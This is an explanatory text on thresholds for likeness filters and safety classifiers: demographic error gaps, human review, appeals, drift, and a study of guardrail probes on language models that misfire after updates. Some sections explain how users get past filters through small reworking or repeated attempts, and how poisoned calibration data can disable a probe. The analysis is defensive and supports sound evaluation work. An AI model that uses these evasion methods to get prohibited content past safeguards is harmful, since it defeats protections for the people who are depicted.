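The Home Office describes Idemia's new algorithm as "without bias". In the laboratory's test, this was true at thresholds from 3052 to 3981, where the software found every person in the database and produced no false positives. Lower thresholds produced false positives and higher ones produced misses, and both kinds of error differed between groups. If lower-quality images bring the scores for matches and non-matches closer together, the range with no errors could disappear.

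The test found no errors, but it also gives only an imprecise estimate of each group's error rate. It ran about ten searches for each of the 60 Black women. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their error rate would be 0.5% if all those searches were independent and 5% if each woman's pictures always gave the same result.

In an earlier laboratory test of software from the Japanese company NEC, differences between demographic groups also depended on the threshold. Computer Weekly's *UK police double down on 'improved' facial recognition* reports no statistically significant differences between groups at a threshold of 0.60. At 0.58 and 0.56, false positives rose and affected more Black people than Asian or White people.

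### A separate threshold for each group

If shifted scores cause the disparity, an operator could compensate by moving the threshold. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.45 for the second group would bring its false match rate back to 1 in 165,000. If the group's same-person scores are also 0.05 higher, both of its error rates would equal the first group's. If its same-person scores are instead the same as the first group's, the matcher would miss 6.7% of the second group's true pairs rather than 2.3%.

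Cognitec's results include an example of each kind:

| Group | Threshold | FPIR | TPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 0.80 | 0.4% | 98.9% |
| Asian men | 0.85 | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| White women | 0.80 | 0.1% | 98.6% |
| Black women | 0.85 | 1.2% | 98.0% |
| Black women | 0.90 | 0.0% | 90.1% |

A threshold of 0.80 for Black men and 0.85 for Asian men gives both groups the same false positive identification rate (FPIR) and similar recall. A shared threshold of 0.80 would give Asian men 13 times as many false positives, and a shared threshold of 0.85 would miss 4.7% of Black men.

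None of the tested thresholds gives Black women results as good as those White women get at 0.80. At 0.85, Black women still have more false positives and more misses than White women have at 0.80. Raising their threshold to 0.90 removes the false positives, but the software then misses nearly one in ten. To close the gap, the software itself would have to improve.

Under the cost rule, separate thresholds are still better, even where they can't make the error rates equal. The rule sets the same probability threshold for everyone, but the same similarity score can correspond to very different probabilities in different groups. If 1% of images are prohibited, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would add about 5 or 6 false blocks for each extra prohibited image caught for White women, and about 615 for Black women. An operator that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false block should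 therefore use 0.80 for White women and 0.85 for Black women. The figure for White women is rough because it depends on a rate that the laboratory rounded to 0.1%.

A filter with a different threshold for each group would have to classify each face by group. A volunteer can state her ethnicity, but a woman in a generated image has only an apparent one, so the operator would be adding a second vague category to a system built to deal with one. Treating images differently by apparent race could also be illegal in some countries.

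A likeness filter can also give each person on the protected list a separate threshold. The operator could compare each politician's photographs with thousands of faces known to belong to other people and set the threshold to give a fixed false match rate. This adjusts for politicians whose faces resemble many others, and the operator doesn't have to record anyone's race. But it doesn't guarantee that users are treated equally. Suppose Black women are 10% of the list but 2% of the faces users generate, and false matches occur only within a group. If every protected person produces the same number of false blocks, 10% of those blocks will fall on that 2% of faces. Comparing each politician with faces that resemble hers would help, but it would raise some thresholds and leave those people less well protected.

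### Equalised odds and better training data

In 2016, Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed *equalised odds*, a standard that requires every group to have the same recall and the same false positive rate. If one group's ROC curve is worse than another's, setting a separate threshold for each group may not be enough to meet the standard. The operator can still meet it by making some decisions for the better-served group at random.

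For example, suppose the operator wants White women to have the same results that Black women have at a threshold of 0.85. It could set White women's threshold to 0.80, then block a random 1.1% of the images that the filter would release and release a random 0.6% of those it would block. Both groups would then have an FPIR of 1.2% and a TPIR of 98.0%. The filter would satisfy equalised odds, but White women would be worse off and Black women no better off. Few people who object to the original disparity would want this remedy. Equalised odds is more useful for measuring a disparity than as a requirement to remove it by any means.

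Better training data could improve the weaker curve, which would help the group with more errors without harming anyone else. The 2019 results for algorithms developed in Asia support this approach, and Idemia's smaller differences show that a better matcher is possible. But the laboratory didn't investigate why Idemia did better, so Idemia's result isn't direct evidence about training data. According to NIST, most false positives come from real anatomical similarity between faces. Training on more photographs might help a matcher distinguish finer differences, but close relatives and lookalikes would remain difficult to tell apart in every group.

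### What the impossibility results rule out

Operators sometimes want a filter to have the same error rates in every group and also the same precision, so that a block is equally likely to be correct whoever the picture shows. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect classifier generally can't do both if the base rates differ. With b for a group's base rate, its error rates and precision always satisfy

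false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If two groups have the same precision and recall but different values of b, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose 2% of generated pictures of men and 0.5% of generated pictures of women are prohibited likenesses, perhaps because most of the politicians users want to forge are men. A filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate for both groups would have a precision of 65% for men and 31% for women. To raise precision for women to 65% without losing recall, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate for women to about 0.25%, a quarter of the rate for men.

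Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 about scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Unless the base rates are equal or the classifier predicts perfectly, scores cannot meet three conditions at once: they are calibrated within each group, prohibited cases have the same average score in every group, and permitted cases do too. Both papers followed a dispute over software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than White ones to be labelled high risk, and the developer replied that its scores were equally predictive for both groups.

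These theorems don't explain the differences in the police test. The laboratory measured FPIR on searches for people who weren't in the database and TPIR on searches for people who were, so neither rate depends on how common true matches are. Different base rates don't prevent a matcher from having the same FPIR and TPIR for Black and White women, so the theorems don't justify a disparity that a better matcher could remove.

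The theorems also take the true labels as given. When likenesses are borderline, the base rate depends on where reviewers draw the line, and they may draw it differently for different groups. In *AlignFace*, described earlier, White and Asian participants weighed some facial features differently when judging faces from their own group than when judging faces from the other. If reviewers see a resemblance more readily between two faces from a less familiar group, they will label more of that group's pictures "prohibited". Some of the filter's false blocks would then count as correct, and its error rates could look equal across groups even if users' experiences differed.

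An operator that has to choose should usually give more weight to equal error rates than to equal precision. Users notice how often the filter blocks their permitted pictures, and the forgeries it misses harm the people it is meant to protect. Precision mainly affects the staff who review blocked images.

### From police searches to likeness filters

The same errors harm different people in a police search and in a likeness filter. When the police search for a stranger's face, a false match can turn someone in the database into a suspect. The National Physical Laboratory found that most of the people wrongly matched were from the same demographic group as the person in the photograph. In a likeness filter, a false match harms a user whose picture of an invented character happens to resemble a politician on the list, not the politician. A comic artist whose characters are mostly young Black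 women could therefore have many more pictures blocked than one who draws older White men, even if neither has ever tried to depict a real person.

Misses also have different consequences in the two uses, because a suspect may benefit when police software fails to recognise them, while a politician loses protection when a likeness filter fails to do so. With Cognitec's error rates at a threshold of 0.90, a filter would let through 170 of every 1,000 forged pictures of Black men and 10 of every 1,000 of Asian men. An operator that looked only at the overall true positive identification rate (TPIR) of 91.9% wouldn't see this difference.

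A filter would normally have a much shorter list than the roughly 180,000 reference images the laboratory assembled for its test. The earlier calculation suggested that an operator protecting 1,000 people could lower the threshold to 0.70, with an FPIR of about 0.2%. By the same formula, the FPIR would be about 0.70% for pictures of Black women and 0.05% for pictures of White men. Recall would be at least 99.5% for all six groups. A shorter list therefore nearly removes the disparity in misses and narrows the absolute gap in false blocks, but pictures of Black women would still be falsely blocked at about 14 times the rate of pictures of White men.

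Those figures assume that the six groups are about equal in size on the list, as they were in the laboratory's reference images. If false matches occurred only within a group, a list with 50 Black women instead of about 167 would reduce their rate from 0.70% to about 0.21%. A list made up mostly of Korean pop stars would raise the rate for pictures of East Asian faces. NIST warns that differences between groups grow when both the stored faces and the faces being searched include many people from the affected group.

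The mix of faces that users generate also affects each group's share of false blocks. The National Physical Laboratory calculated how this mix would affect police face searches at a threshold of 0.70. If the police searched for equal numbers of people from each group, 37% of the top wrong matches would be Black women and 4% would be White men. If the searches followed arrest figures instead, those shares would be 9% and 29%. White men would then account for more wrong matches than Black women, even though each search for a White man would still be much less likely to produce one. An operator should therefore report the false-block rate for each group as well as the number of blocks.

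The police results are good evidence that a likeness filter based on face matching could treat groups unequally, since it would use the same kind of software. They are weak evidence about how large the differences would be or which groups would be worst off, because the filter would probably use a different matcher, and generated faces may be more alike than real ones within some groups if the generator was trained on few examples of them. In the study of generated celebrities described earlier, Alper and colleagues found that a matcher's scores agreed with human ratings much less for some racial groups than for others. This finding gives reason to expect unequal errors near the boundary, though it doesn't measure them.

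There seems to be no published audit of a likeness filter's errors by demographic group. The OpenAI rates given earlier are broken down by type of content. The refusal rates in *Physiognomy Revisited* measure how systems react to words such as "gay", not how they match faces.

An outside auditor could generate pictures of invented people from each group and count how many the filter blocks, then measure misses with pictures of consenting people on the list. To see 30 false blocks, the minimum that Mansfield and Wayman recommend, the auditor would need about 4,300 independent pictures of Black women at a false-block rate of 0.70% and about 60,000 of White men at 0.05%. The auditor would also need reviewers from each group to judge the blocked pictures, because some of the invented faces will actually look like someone on the list.

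## Using two thresholds, human review and appeals

A filter with a single threshold treats an image that barely reaches the threshold the same way as an unmistakable forgery. An operator can instead set two thresholds. The filter releases images that score below the lower one, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person or a slower system. The scores between the two thresholds are the *review band*.

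### When a review is worth its cost

The engineer C. K. Chow published the classic analysis of classifiers that can decline to decide in 1970. His reasoning extends easily to errors with different costs. Let p be the probability that an image is prohibited, F the cost of a false block and M the cost of a miss, as in the two-way cost rule. Let r be the cost of a review, including the reviewer's time and the user's wait. If reviewers are always right, the expected costs are

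release: p × M
block: (1 − p) × F
review: r

Releasing is cheaper than reviewing when p is below r/M, and blocking is cheaper than reviewing when p is above 1 − r/F. There is a band between these two thresholds only if r/M is less than 1 − r/F, which rearranges to

r < MF/(M + F)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of an automatic decision when p is F/(F + M), where blocking and releasing have the same expected cost. A review can't reduce the expected cost by more than that for any image.

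Suppose a false block has a loss of 1, a miss a loss of 4 and a review a loss of 0.2. The filter should release images that score below 0.05, block those above 0.8 and send the rest to review, including the image of the senator in the hotel bar, which scores 0.7. With only one threshold, it would block everything above 0.2. The table shows the results of both methods on the 1,000 invented images from earlier.

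| Score | Images | One threshold | Cost | Two thresholds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | Block | 2 | Block | 2 |
| 0.7 | 20 | Block | 6 | Review | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 | Block | 10 | Review | 4 |
| 0.3 | 20 | Block | 14 | Review | 4 |
| near 0 | 920 | Release | 8 | Release | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 40 | | 22 |

An operator with enough staff to review only 20 images should choose those scored 0.3 rather than 0.5. Without review, the filter would block all 20, and 14 of them are permitted. If a review cost 0.8 or more, no image would be worth reviewing.

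A large generator can't feasibly have people review 6% of its images. If OpenAI sent one in a thousand of its 4 billion weekly images to human review, and each took 30 seconds, it would need more than 800 full-time reviewers. Many users would also rather reword a prompt than wait ten minutes. Human review before release therefore makes most sense for a narrow band of images that could do serious harm. A slower model could check the others.

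The operator can also have the system redraw a likeness with a different face. A user who wanted an invented senator still gets nearly what they asked for, while one who wanted the real politician loses only what the rule forbids. This doesn't work for edits to uploaded photographs, because the user wants to keep the face.

### When reviewers are wrong or disagree

Suppose reviewers release a share v of the prohibited images they see and block a share u of the permitted ones. The expected cost of a review becomes

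r + p × v × M + (1 − p) × u × F

With the same costs as before, the band shrinks quickly as reviewers make more errors:

| Reviewers' error rate (both kinds) | Release below | Block above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 40% | no band | no band |

At an error rate of 10%, the filter should block the senator's picture without a review.

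The operator has to measure these error rates on images from the band, because borderline cases collect there. Suppose reviewers correctly judge 98% of clear images and 70% of borderline ones. They would be right 97% of the time on a test set where 5% of images are borderline, but only 81% of the time in a band where 60% are.

Calling a reviewer "right" about a borderline image also assumes there is a right answer. If 55% of judges see a likeness in the senator's picture even when they know all the facts, a randomly chosen reviewer will block it 55% of the time. The expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of blocking and releasing, so it can't be below the lower of the two. If the costs vary with the share of judges who see a likeness, blocking costs 0.45, releasing costs 2.20 and leaving it to one reviewer costs 1.24, plus the cost of the review. An operator that can already predict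 the 55% would do better to apply its cost rule directly.

Reviewers are more useful when the doubt is about facts, because they can often settle it by checking the user's earlier prompts or a record of consent. If a picture is still borderline after that, the operator's policy staff could decide how to treat pictures of that kind and write the decision down, so that the result doesn't depend on which reviewer is on shift.

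Review also can't correct mistakes outside the band. A classifier that scores nearly every image 0 or 1 will send few of its errors to reviewers.

### Asking the person depicted

YouTube's likeness detection tool lets the person in a video make the first decision. The tool checks uploaded videos rather than a generator's outputs, but a generator's operator could use the same approach for pictures that users publish.

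To enrol, a person gives YouTube a government-issued ID and a short selfie video. The system searches each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people and lists possible matches for them to review. Enrolled people can request removal under YouTube's privacy rules, make a copyright complaint, or archive the match and leave the video up. A removal request doesn't guarantee removal. YouTube considers factors such as whether the person is uniquely identifiable, whether the video is realistic, and whether it has value as parody or satire. A filter would have to apply the same vague criteria, but YouTube has to apply them only when somebody objects.

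The tool has spread quickly. *Likeness detection* (Rijo, 2026) traces it from a partnership with the talent agency CAA, announced in December 2024, to a general rollout that began in October 2025 with creators in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme. A pilot for politicians, officials and journalists followed in March 2026. In April, celebrities became eligible even if they had no channel (YouTube, 2026, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*). PPC Land reports that YouTube announced the extension to all creators aged 18 and over on 16 May, though the tool was still experimental and unavailable in some countries. TikTok was testing a similar tool by July (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*).

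It is hard to tell how many people use YouTube's deepfake detection tool. TheWrap's *YouTube Expands AI Deepfake Detection Tool to Journalists, Politicians* gives over 5,000 creators for the October rollout, while *YouTube's New Tool Lets Politicians Hunt Down AI Deepfakes of Themselves* (Small, 2026) gives 4 million for 2025. The larger figure is probably the number of people who were eligible.

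YouTube acknowledges that the tool may list genuine footage, such as clips from a creator's own videos that other channels have uploaded, and that it misses some AI-generated videos. When the tool lists genuine footage, the face match is correct and the mistake is about whether AI made or altered the video, so a stricter face-matching threshold wouldn't fix it.

### What few removal requests can show

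Amjad Hanif, YouTube's vice president of creator products, said in March 2026 that creators "may see lots of matches" but that the number of removal requests was "actually very small", according to a Verge article reposted by techyes as *Youtube is expanding its ai deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* also quotes him as saying that most of the content turned out to be "fairly benign or additive to their overall business".

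The number of removal requests doesn't measure the tool's accuracy. Suppose the tool lists 1,000 videos and creators ask YouTube to remove 20. The other 980 could be AI-generated videos that the creators don't mind, genuine clips, pictures of strangers, or harmful fakes that nobody reviewed, so the tool's precision could be anywhere from 2% to 100%. To measure precision, YouTube would have to label a random sample of matches. To measure recall, it would need a set of fakes found some other way, because YouTube can't tell from the requests how many fakes the tool missed.

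Because the number is small, automatic blocking would probably remove many videos that the people in them are happy to leave up. In the invented example, it would remove 49 such videos for each one that somebody wanted removed. But Hanif was describing creators, who often benefit from attention. A politician shown taking a bribe, or a private person in a sexual video, may feel very differently.

YouTube has since made its response to a match stronger. Since August 2026, a match can lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, lists the grounds on which an uploader can dispute one:

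- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- the content was not altered or made with AI
- the person doesn't appear in the video

Counting successful disputes on each ground would help YouTube find the cause of its errors. Many successes on the last ground would suggest that the face-matching threshold is too low, while many on the third would suggest errors by the AI detector. YouTube hasn't published how often disputes succeed or how long they take.

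### Stricter rules in some contexts

An operator can also vary the threshold with the situation. OpenAI did something like this in Sora, its discontinued video app. People who set up their own likeness as a "character" could switch on stricter safeguards, which limited embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. Videos made from uploaded photographs of people had stricter safeguards than characters did, and photographs of children and young-looking people had stricter ones still. OpenAI didn't say whether "stricter" meant lower thresholds, more prohibited categories or both.

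The cost rule supports this ordering. The owner of a character had consented in person, could see every video that used it, including other users' drafts, and could delete any of them, so a miss was easier to correct. For an uploaded photograph, OpenAI had only the uploader's word that the people in it had consented. If a miss is as bad as a false block for a character, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad for a photograph of an adult and 19 times as bad for one of a child, the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.05.

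These thresholds should apply to the score for what happens to the person in the video, such as sexual content or humiliation. A resemblance score adds little when the user has uploaded a photograph, because the video will obviously show a real person.

### Buffers in age checks

Applying a stricter rule to "young-looking" people requires judging who looks young, which is also uncertain. The standard way for shops and websites that sell age-restricted products to handle this is a *Challenge 25* policy. Customers must be 18 to buy, but only those who look at least 25 can skip the ID check. If software estimates the customer's age at 25 or over, the sale goes ahead. Otherwise, the customer has to prove their age another way. The seven-year buffer allows for errors in the estimate.

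In this test, a false positive is someone under 18 whose estimated age is 25 or more. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, a NIST report with later updates, measured how the buffer affects both kinds of error. On photographs taken in US immigration offices, an algorithm from the company Regula wrongly passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds when the challenge age was 25 and 0.5% when it was 28. The share of adults it sent for a second check rose from 12.6% to 19.0%. A nightclub, whose customers are mostly young, would have to check a far larger share, because these figures give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71.

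If one customer in ten is 17 and the rest are adults, raising the challenge age to 28 adds about 30 checks of adults for each extra 17-year-old caught. If one in a hundred is 17, it adds about 330. The buffer also protects some groups better than others. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm passed about 7% of 17-year-old women born in East Africa and 0.3% of their male counterparts.

The best algorithms have improved since NIST's first results in May 2024, when false positive rates on these photographs ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from nist accs*. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in the results of 15 May 2026 was 1.7%, plus or minus 1 percentage point, for an algorithm from Dermalog. These figures appear to be for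 17-year-olds. The latest gain is small, since an algorithm from Idemia had already reached 1.9% by August 2025.

Challenge 25 works well because a passport can prove a customer's age, but no document can resolve the case of a generated face or a borderline likeness. Without such a check, a buffer only trades false negatives for false positives. OpenAI's child classifier, for example, labelled many adults as children.

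Age checks and image filters are also both easier to get past when people can try again. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the algorithms on a one-minute phone video of one of the report's authors, and the age estimates changed as he talked, smiled and frowned. The published error rates don't cover customers who keep trying. If each forged picture has a 5% chance of scoring below a filter's lower threshold, a user who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. An operator could lower both thresholds for a user whose recent images have repeatedly landed in the review band.

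### Appeals as a remedy

Appeals let the operator reserve human attention for blocks that users care about, but they help only if somebody examines the case properly and soon enough. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026) describes a copyright case in which this didn't happen. A company's automated tool claimed Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. YouTube removed the video, put a strike on her channel and rejected both of her appeals. The company dropped its claim within minutes of an email from a 404 Media reporter.

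One case can't show how often appeals fail, and likeness claims don't carry strikes. But a likeness filter could fail in the same way if the same system decided both the original case and the appeal.

Appeals can also take too long. YouTube gives copyright claimants 30 days to respond to a dispute, according to its *Dispute a Content ID claim*. An artist would have no use for a cartoon about the day's news after that long. People who complain about a fake can also face delays. YouTube gives the uploader 48 hours to act on a privacy complaint before starting its own review, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube will remove videos that include “realistic” genAI recreations of people’s faces*.

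### Appeals as data

Appeals are an unreliable basis for measuring or retraining a filter, because only some users appeal. Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 images, 2,000 of them wrongly. If users appeal 5% of the wrongful blocks and 1% of the correct ones, there will be 100 justified appeals and 80 unjustified ones. Even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, 56% of appeals will succeed, and successful appeals will make up 1% of all blocks, whereas the true share of wrongful blocks is 20%.

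People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical users. A professional satirist may contest every block, while someone making a birthday card may give up. A classifier retrained on successful appeals would learn more about satire than about birthday cards. It would learn nothing about prohibited images that it failed to block, because nobody appeals when their own image is released. Labels from human review are similarly limited, since they cover only images that score between the two thresholds.

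A random audit avoids these problems. If reviewers labelled 400 randomly chosen blocks, they could estimate the 20% figure to within about 4 percentage points. Misses are rarer among released images, so the operator should sample more heavily just below the threshold and weight the results to compensate. If it reviews 1 in 10 images in that range and 1 in 10,000 elsewhere, a miss in the first sample stands for 10 misses and a miss in the second for 10,000. The reviewers shouldn't know what the filter decided, because the decision might influence their labels.

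### Delay, privacy and labour

Each design puts its costs on different people.

| Design | Delay | Personal data | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Users wait for images in the band | Reviewers see private images and prompts | The operator's reviewers |
| Notifying the person depicted | The fake stays up until someone acts | A face template for everyone enrolled | The person depicted, then the platform's staff |
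| Thresholds by context | None | Sometimes an estimate of age | Staff who set and test each threshold |
| Age buffer with a second check | A wait for anyone who looks too young | A face image, and often an ID document | Customers and whoever checks the documents |
| Appeals | Hours to weeks after a block | Reviewers see the disputed image | The blocked user, then reviewers |

The loss of privacy is greatest with systems that recognise particular people. Age estimation software can delete a photograph as soon as it has estimated an age, but a face matcher has to keep a template of everyone it protects. YouTube stores the template, the selfie video and the person's legal name for up to three years after they last sign in, unless they leave the programme earlier. It also scans the faces of everyone else in new videos, including children, though it discards those scans immediately. An operator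 could build a famous politician's template from published photographs, but someone who isn't famous would have to provide a picture of their face to get the same protection.

Enrolling more people also increases the total number of false matches, as does a longer protected list. Extra evidence can reduce that number. Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September to make its matches more accurate.

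Notification requires the people being protected to sort through these errors. If new uploads contained 10 million different faces a day and the false match rate were one in a million, each enrolled person would get about ten false matches a day, regardless of how many others had enrolled. An actor's agency could pay someone to check them, but the dentist would have to do it herself.

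## How thresholds go out of date

An operator chooses a threshold to suit its current outputs, users, models and policy. *Drift* is any later change in these that alters the errors the same threshold produces.

### Four kinds of drift

Suppose the operator in the million-image example keeps its threshold at 0.85, and an election raises the share of prohibited images from 1% to 5%. The filter still catches 97.4% of prohibited images and wrongly blocks 0.2% of permitted ones, but misses rise from 260 to 1,300 per million. Precision improves from 83% to 96%, so a team that looked only at blocked images would think the filter was doing better. A change in the base rate can also change which threshold is best. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would now add about 30 false blocks for each extra catch, compared with 155 before, so an operator that considers a miss 50 times as bad as a false block should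 now lower it.

A new image generator can change both recall and the false positive rate, even if users ask for the same things. Suppose its invented faces score 0.05 higher against real people than the old generator's did. If the hypothetical matcher from earlier used a threshold of 0.40 and a protected list of 1,000 people, the share of innocent faces blocked would rise from 0.6% to more than 8%. If the new generator's likenesses of real people score lower than the old one's, recall falls.

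A new policy changes the correct labels for some outputs but not the classifier's scores. When an operator extends its ban to another politician, pictures of him that the filter correctly released become misses. If he later consents to being shown, pictures that it correctly blocked become false positives. OpenAI's changes to its rules on public figures would have had both effects. Adding people to the protected list also produces more false matches, as shown earlier.

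Users can also adapt to the filter. Recall falls as people who want prohibited images learn what gets through. The false-block rate may fall too, because honest users learn what to avoid, but they still don't get the pictures they wanted.

### A new model under an old threshold

The most detailed measurements of an outdated threshold come from text classifiers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, a November 2026 study by Yusuf Khalid Shire and Sang-Chul Kim, tested *guardrail probes*. These small classifiers score a prompt for harmfulness using a language model's internal activations as it processes the prompt. Replacing the model changes the scores, even for identical prompts. An operator that replaced the network inside its face matcher but kept the old threshold would have the same problem.

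Shire and Kim used 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, each pair a model and its successor. They trained a probe on each older model and set its threshold to flag at most 1% of a set of benign prompts. Then they ran the same test prompts on the newer model without changing the probe or threshold. They trained five versions of each probe. They divided the benign prompts between setting the threshold and testing it in 1,000 different ways, because a 1% threshold set on 1,000 prompts depends on only about ten of them. They repeated the test on a second dataset for two of the pairs, for 18 results in all.

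A result counted as damaged if the false positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. Eleven of the 18 were damaged, ten with too many false positives and one with too few. Yet ranking quality, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), never changed by more than 0.006. Under an earlier benchmark's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUC drops by 0.05 or ends up below 0.70, and none of the 18 met either criterion.

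| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| OLMo 2 7B, between two training stages | 1.05 | 82.9%, 83.7% | 0.986, 0.986 |
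| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

(A base model has learned only to continue text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The table gives a multiple of 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the 1,000 divisions. In the last row, the probe's recall fell by half. AUC fell slightly in both cases, so an operator couldn't have learned from it that one filter had become far too strict and the other far too lax.

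If the scores of benign prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold set 2.33 standard deviations above their mean flags about 1% of them. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the same threshold flags about 9%. AUC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount. In the study, changes in the mean and spread of benign scores accounted for the new false positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 comparisons.

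The figure of 11 in 18 probably overstates the risk from a routine update. Eight of the nine results in the first group were damaged, but nearly all of that group's updates replaced a base model with an instruct model. In the second group, which Shire and Kim selected by a rule fixed in advance, three of nine were damaged, or two of eight without the one update that also started from a base model. The groups also differed in how the models received the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference. Loosening the target to allow 5% false positives reduced the number of damaged results to 6 of 18.

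Even a small update to a model can disturb its threshold. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model on three datasets, and the two datasets designed to make the model safer disturbed the threshold at least five times as much as the general one. With every dataset, the disturbance was greatest after 25 training steps, the shortest run they tried, rather than after 400.

### Resetting the threshold

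Shire and Kim detected the damage with little effort by scoring the stored benign prompts with the new model and counting how many reached the old threshold. Across probes on many different model layers, this count identified 94% of damaged cases and cleared 89% of undamaged ones. A rule based on AUC identified 2% of the damaged cases.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored benign prompts also worked well. In all nine results from the first group, the average false positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The reset required no new labels because the prompts were already known to be benign. But a reset restores only the rate it targets, so recall can still be lower than before the update. For the Mistral update in the first row, recall after the reset was 35.1%, compared with 39.6% for the old model at the same false positive rate.

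The stored examples have to be correctly labelled. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of the 1,000 benign prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. A 1% cap allows ten of 1,000 prompts to reach the threshold. The harmful prompts filled all ten places, so the threshold rose above the score of every benign prompt. Shire and Kim were simulating sabotage, but careless labelling could have the same effect on a likeness filter. If a set of 1,000 "permitted" images included ten unmistakable portraits of politicians, the filter could miss nearly all the images it should block.

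Unlabelled traffic is a poor substitute for stored examples. Shire and Kim also tried keeping the share of traffic above the threshold constant across the update. When the proportion of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% during the update, the false positive rate fell to less than a third of its target, and recall fell to between 21% and 32%. The threshold had to rise because the extra harmful prompts took up most of the fixed share of traffic above it. This method therefore makes the filter more lenient when violations become more common.

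### Moving just past the line

Adaptation differs from the other kinds of drift because the threshold causes it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that learns children from homes with many books do better. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

"Strategic Classification" models attempts to get past a classifier as a game between a Jury, which publishes the classifier, and a Contestant, who sees it and can change the input at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1, so the Contestant will accept any cost below 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance, but will change the input no more than necessary. If the cost depends on a single scale, such as the number of books in a home, the Jury's best reply is to move the threshold by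 as far as Contestants are willing to go. A school that wants pupils from homes with at least 100 books, and knows parents will buy up to 50 more to get a place, should ask for 150.

Users want their images to score low on a likeness filter. Suppose the threshold for the 1,000 invented images is 0.7, and 7 of the 14 users whose prohibited images scored 0.7 rework them until they score 0.5, though they are still likenesses.

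| Score | Images before | Share prohibited before | Images after | Share prohibited after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 70% | 13 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 50% | 27 | 63% |

Recall falls from 64% to 50%. Scores near the threshold also no longer rank images correctly, because an image that scores 0.5 is now more likely to be prohibited than one that scores 0.7. The cost rule assumes calibrated scores, so an operator that applied it using the old calibration would get the wrong threshold.

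The example assumes that the reworked images are still likenesses. If a user makes the senator look less like the politician until the image passes the filter, the result may no longer break the rule, in which case the filter has worked. How often this happens depends on how well the score tracks what viewers recognise. Hardt and colleagues make a similar point about spam. A spammer can easily change the number of words in a message, but removing the link defeats the purpose of sending it. Similarly, a likeness filter is hardest to game when users can lower the score only by reducing the resemblance.

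Hardt and colleagues tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the researchers had misjudged how hard gaming was for spammers. But the gaming was simulated, so the test doesn't show how real spammers would respond.

Keeping the threshold secret helps only for a while. Hardt and colleagues point out that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can often infer it from the classifier's decisions. Each time an image generator blocks or releases an image, the user learns something about the classifier.

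### Ten attempts

Users can also get past a filter without learning anything, simply by trying again. The filters on OpenAI's Images 2.0 missed 3.9% of the prohibited images in its test. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten prohibited images got through would be

1 − (1 − 0.039)^10 ≈ 0.33

For 100 images, it would be 98%.

These are chances per prohibited image, and not every prompt produces a prohibited image. In OpenAI's test, 22% of the images were violations, so at least one of ten prompts would get a prohibited image past the classifier about 8% of the time. The chance is about the same in thinking mode, where fewer violations offset the higher miss rate.

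Real attempts aren't independent, partly because some requests are much harder to catch than others. In the extreme case, the filters would always miss the same 3.9% of requests and always catch the rest, so repeating a request ten times would gain the user nothing. If each request's chance of getting through stays fixed, repeating requests can't succeed more often on average than the independent calculation predicts, whatever the mix of easy and hard requests.

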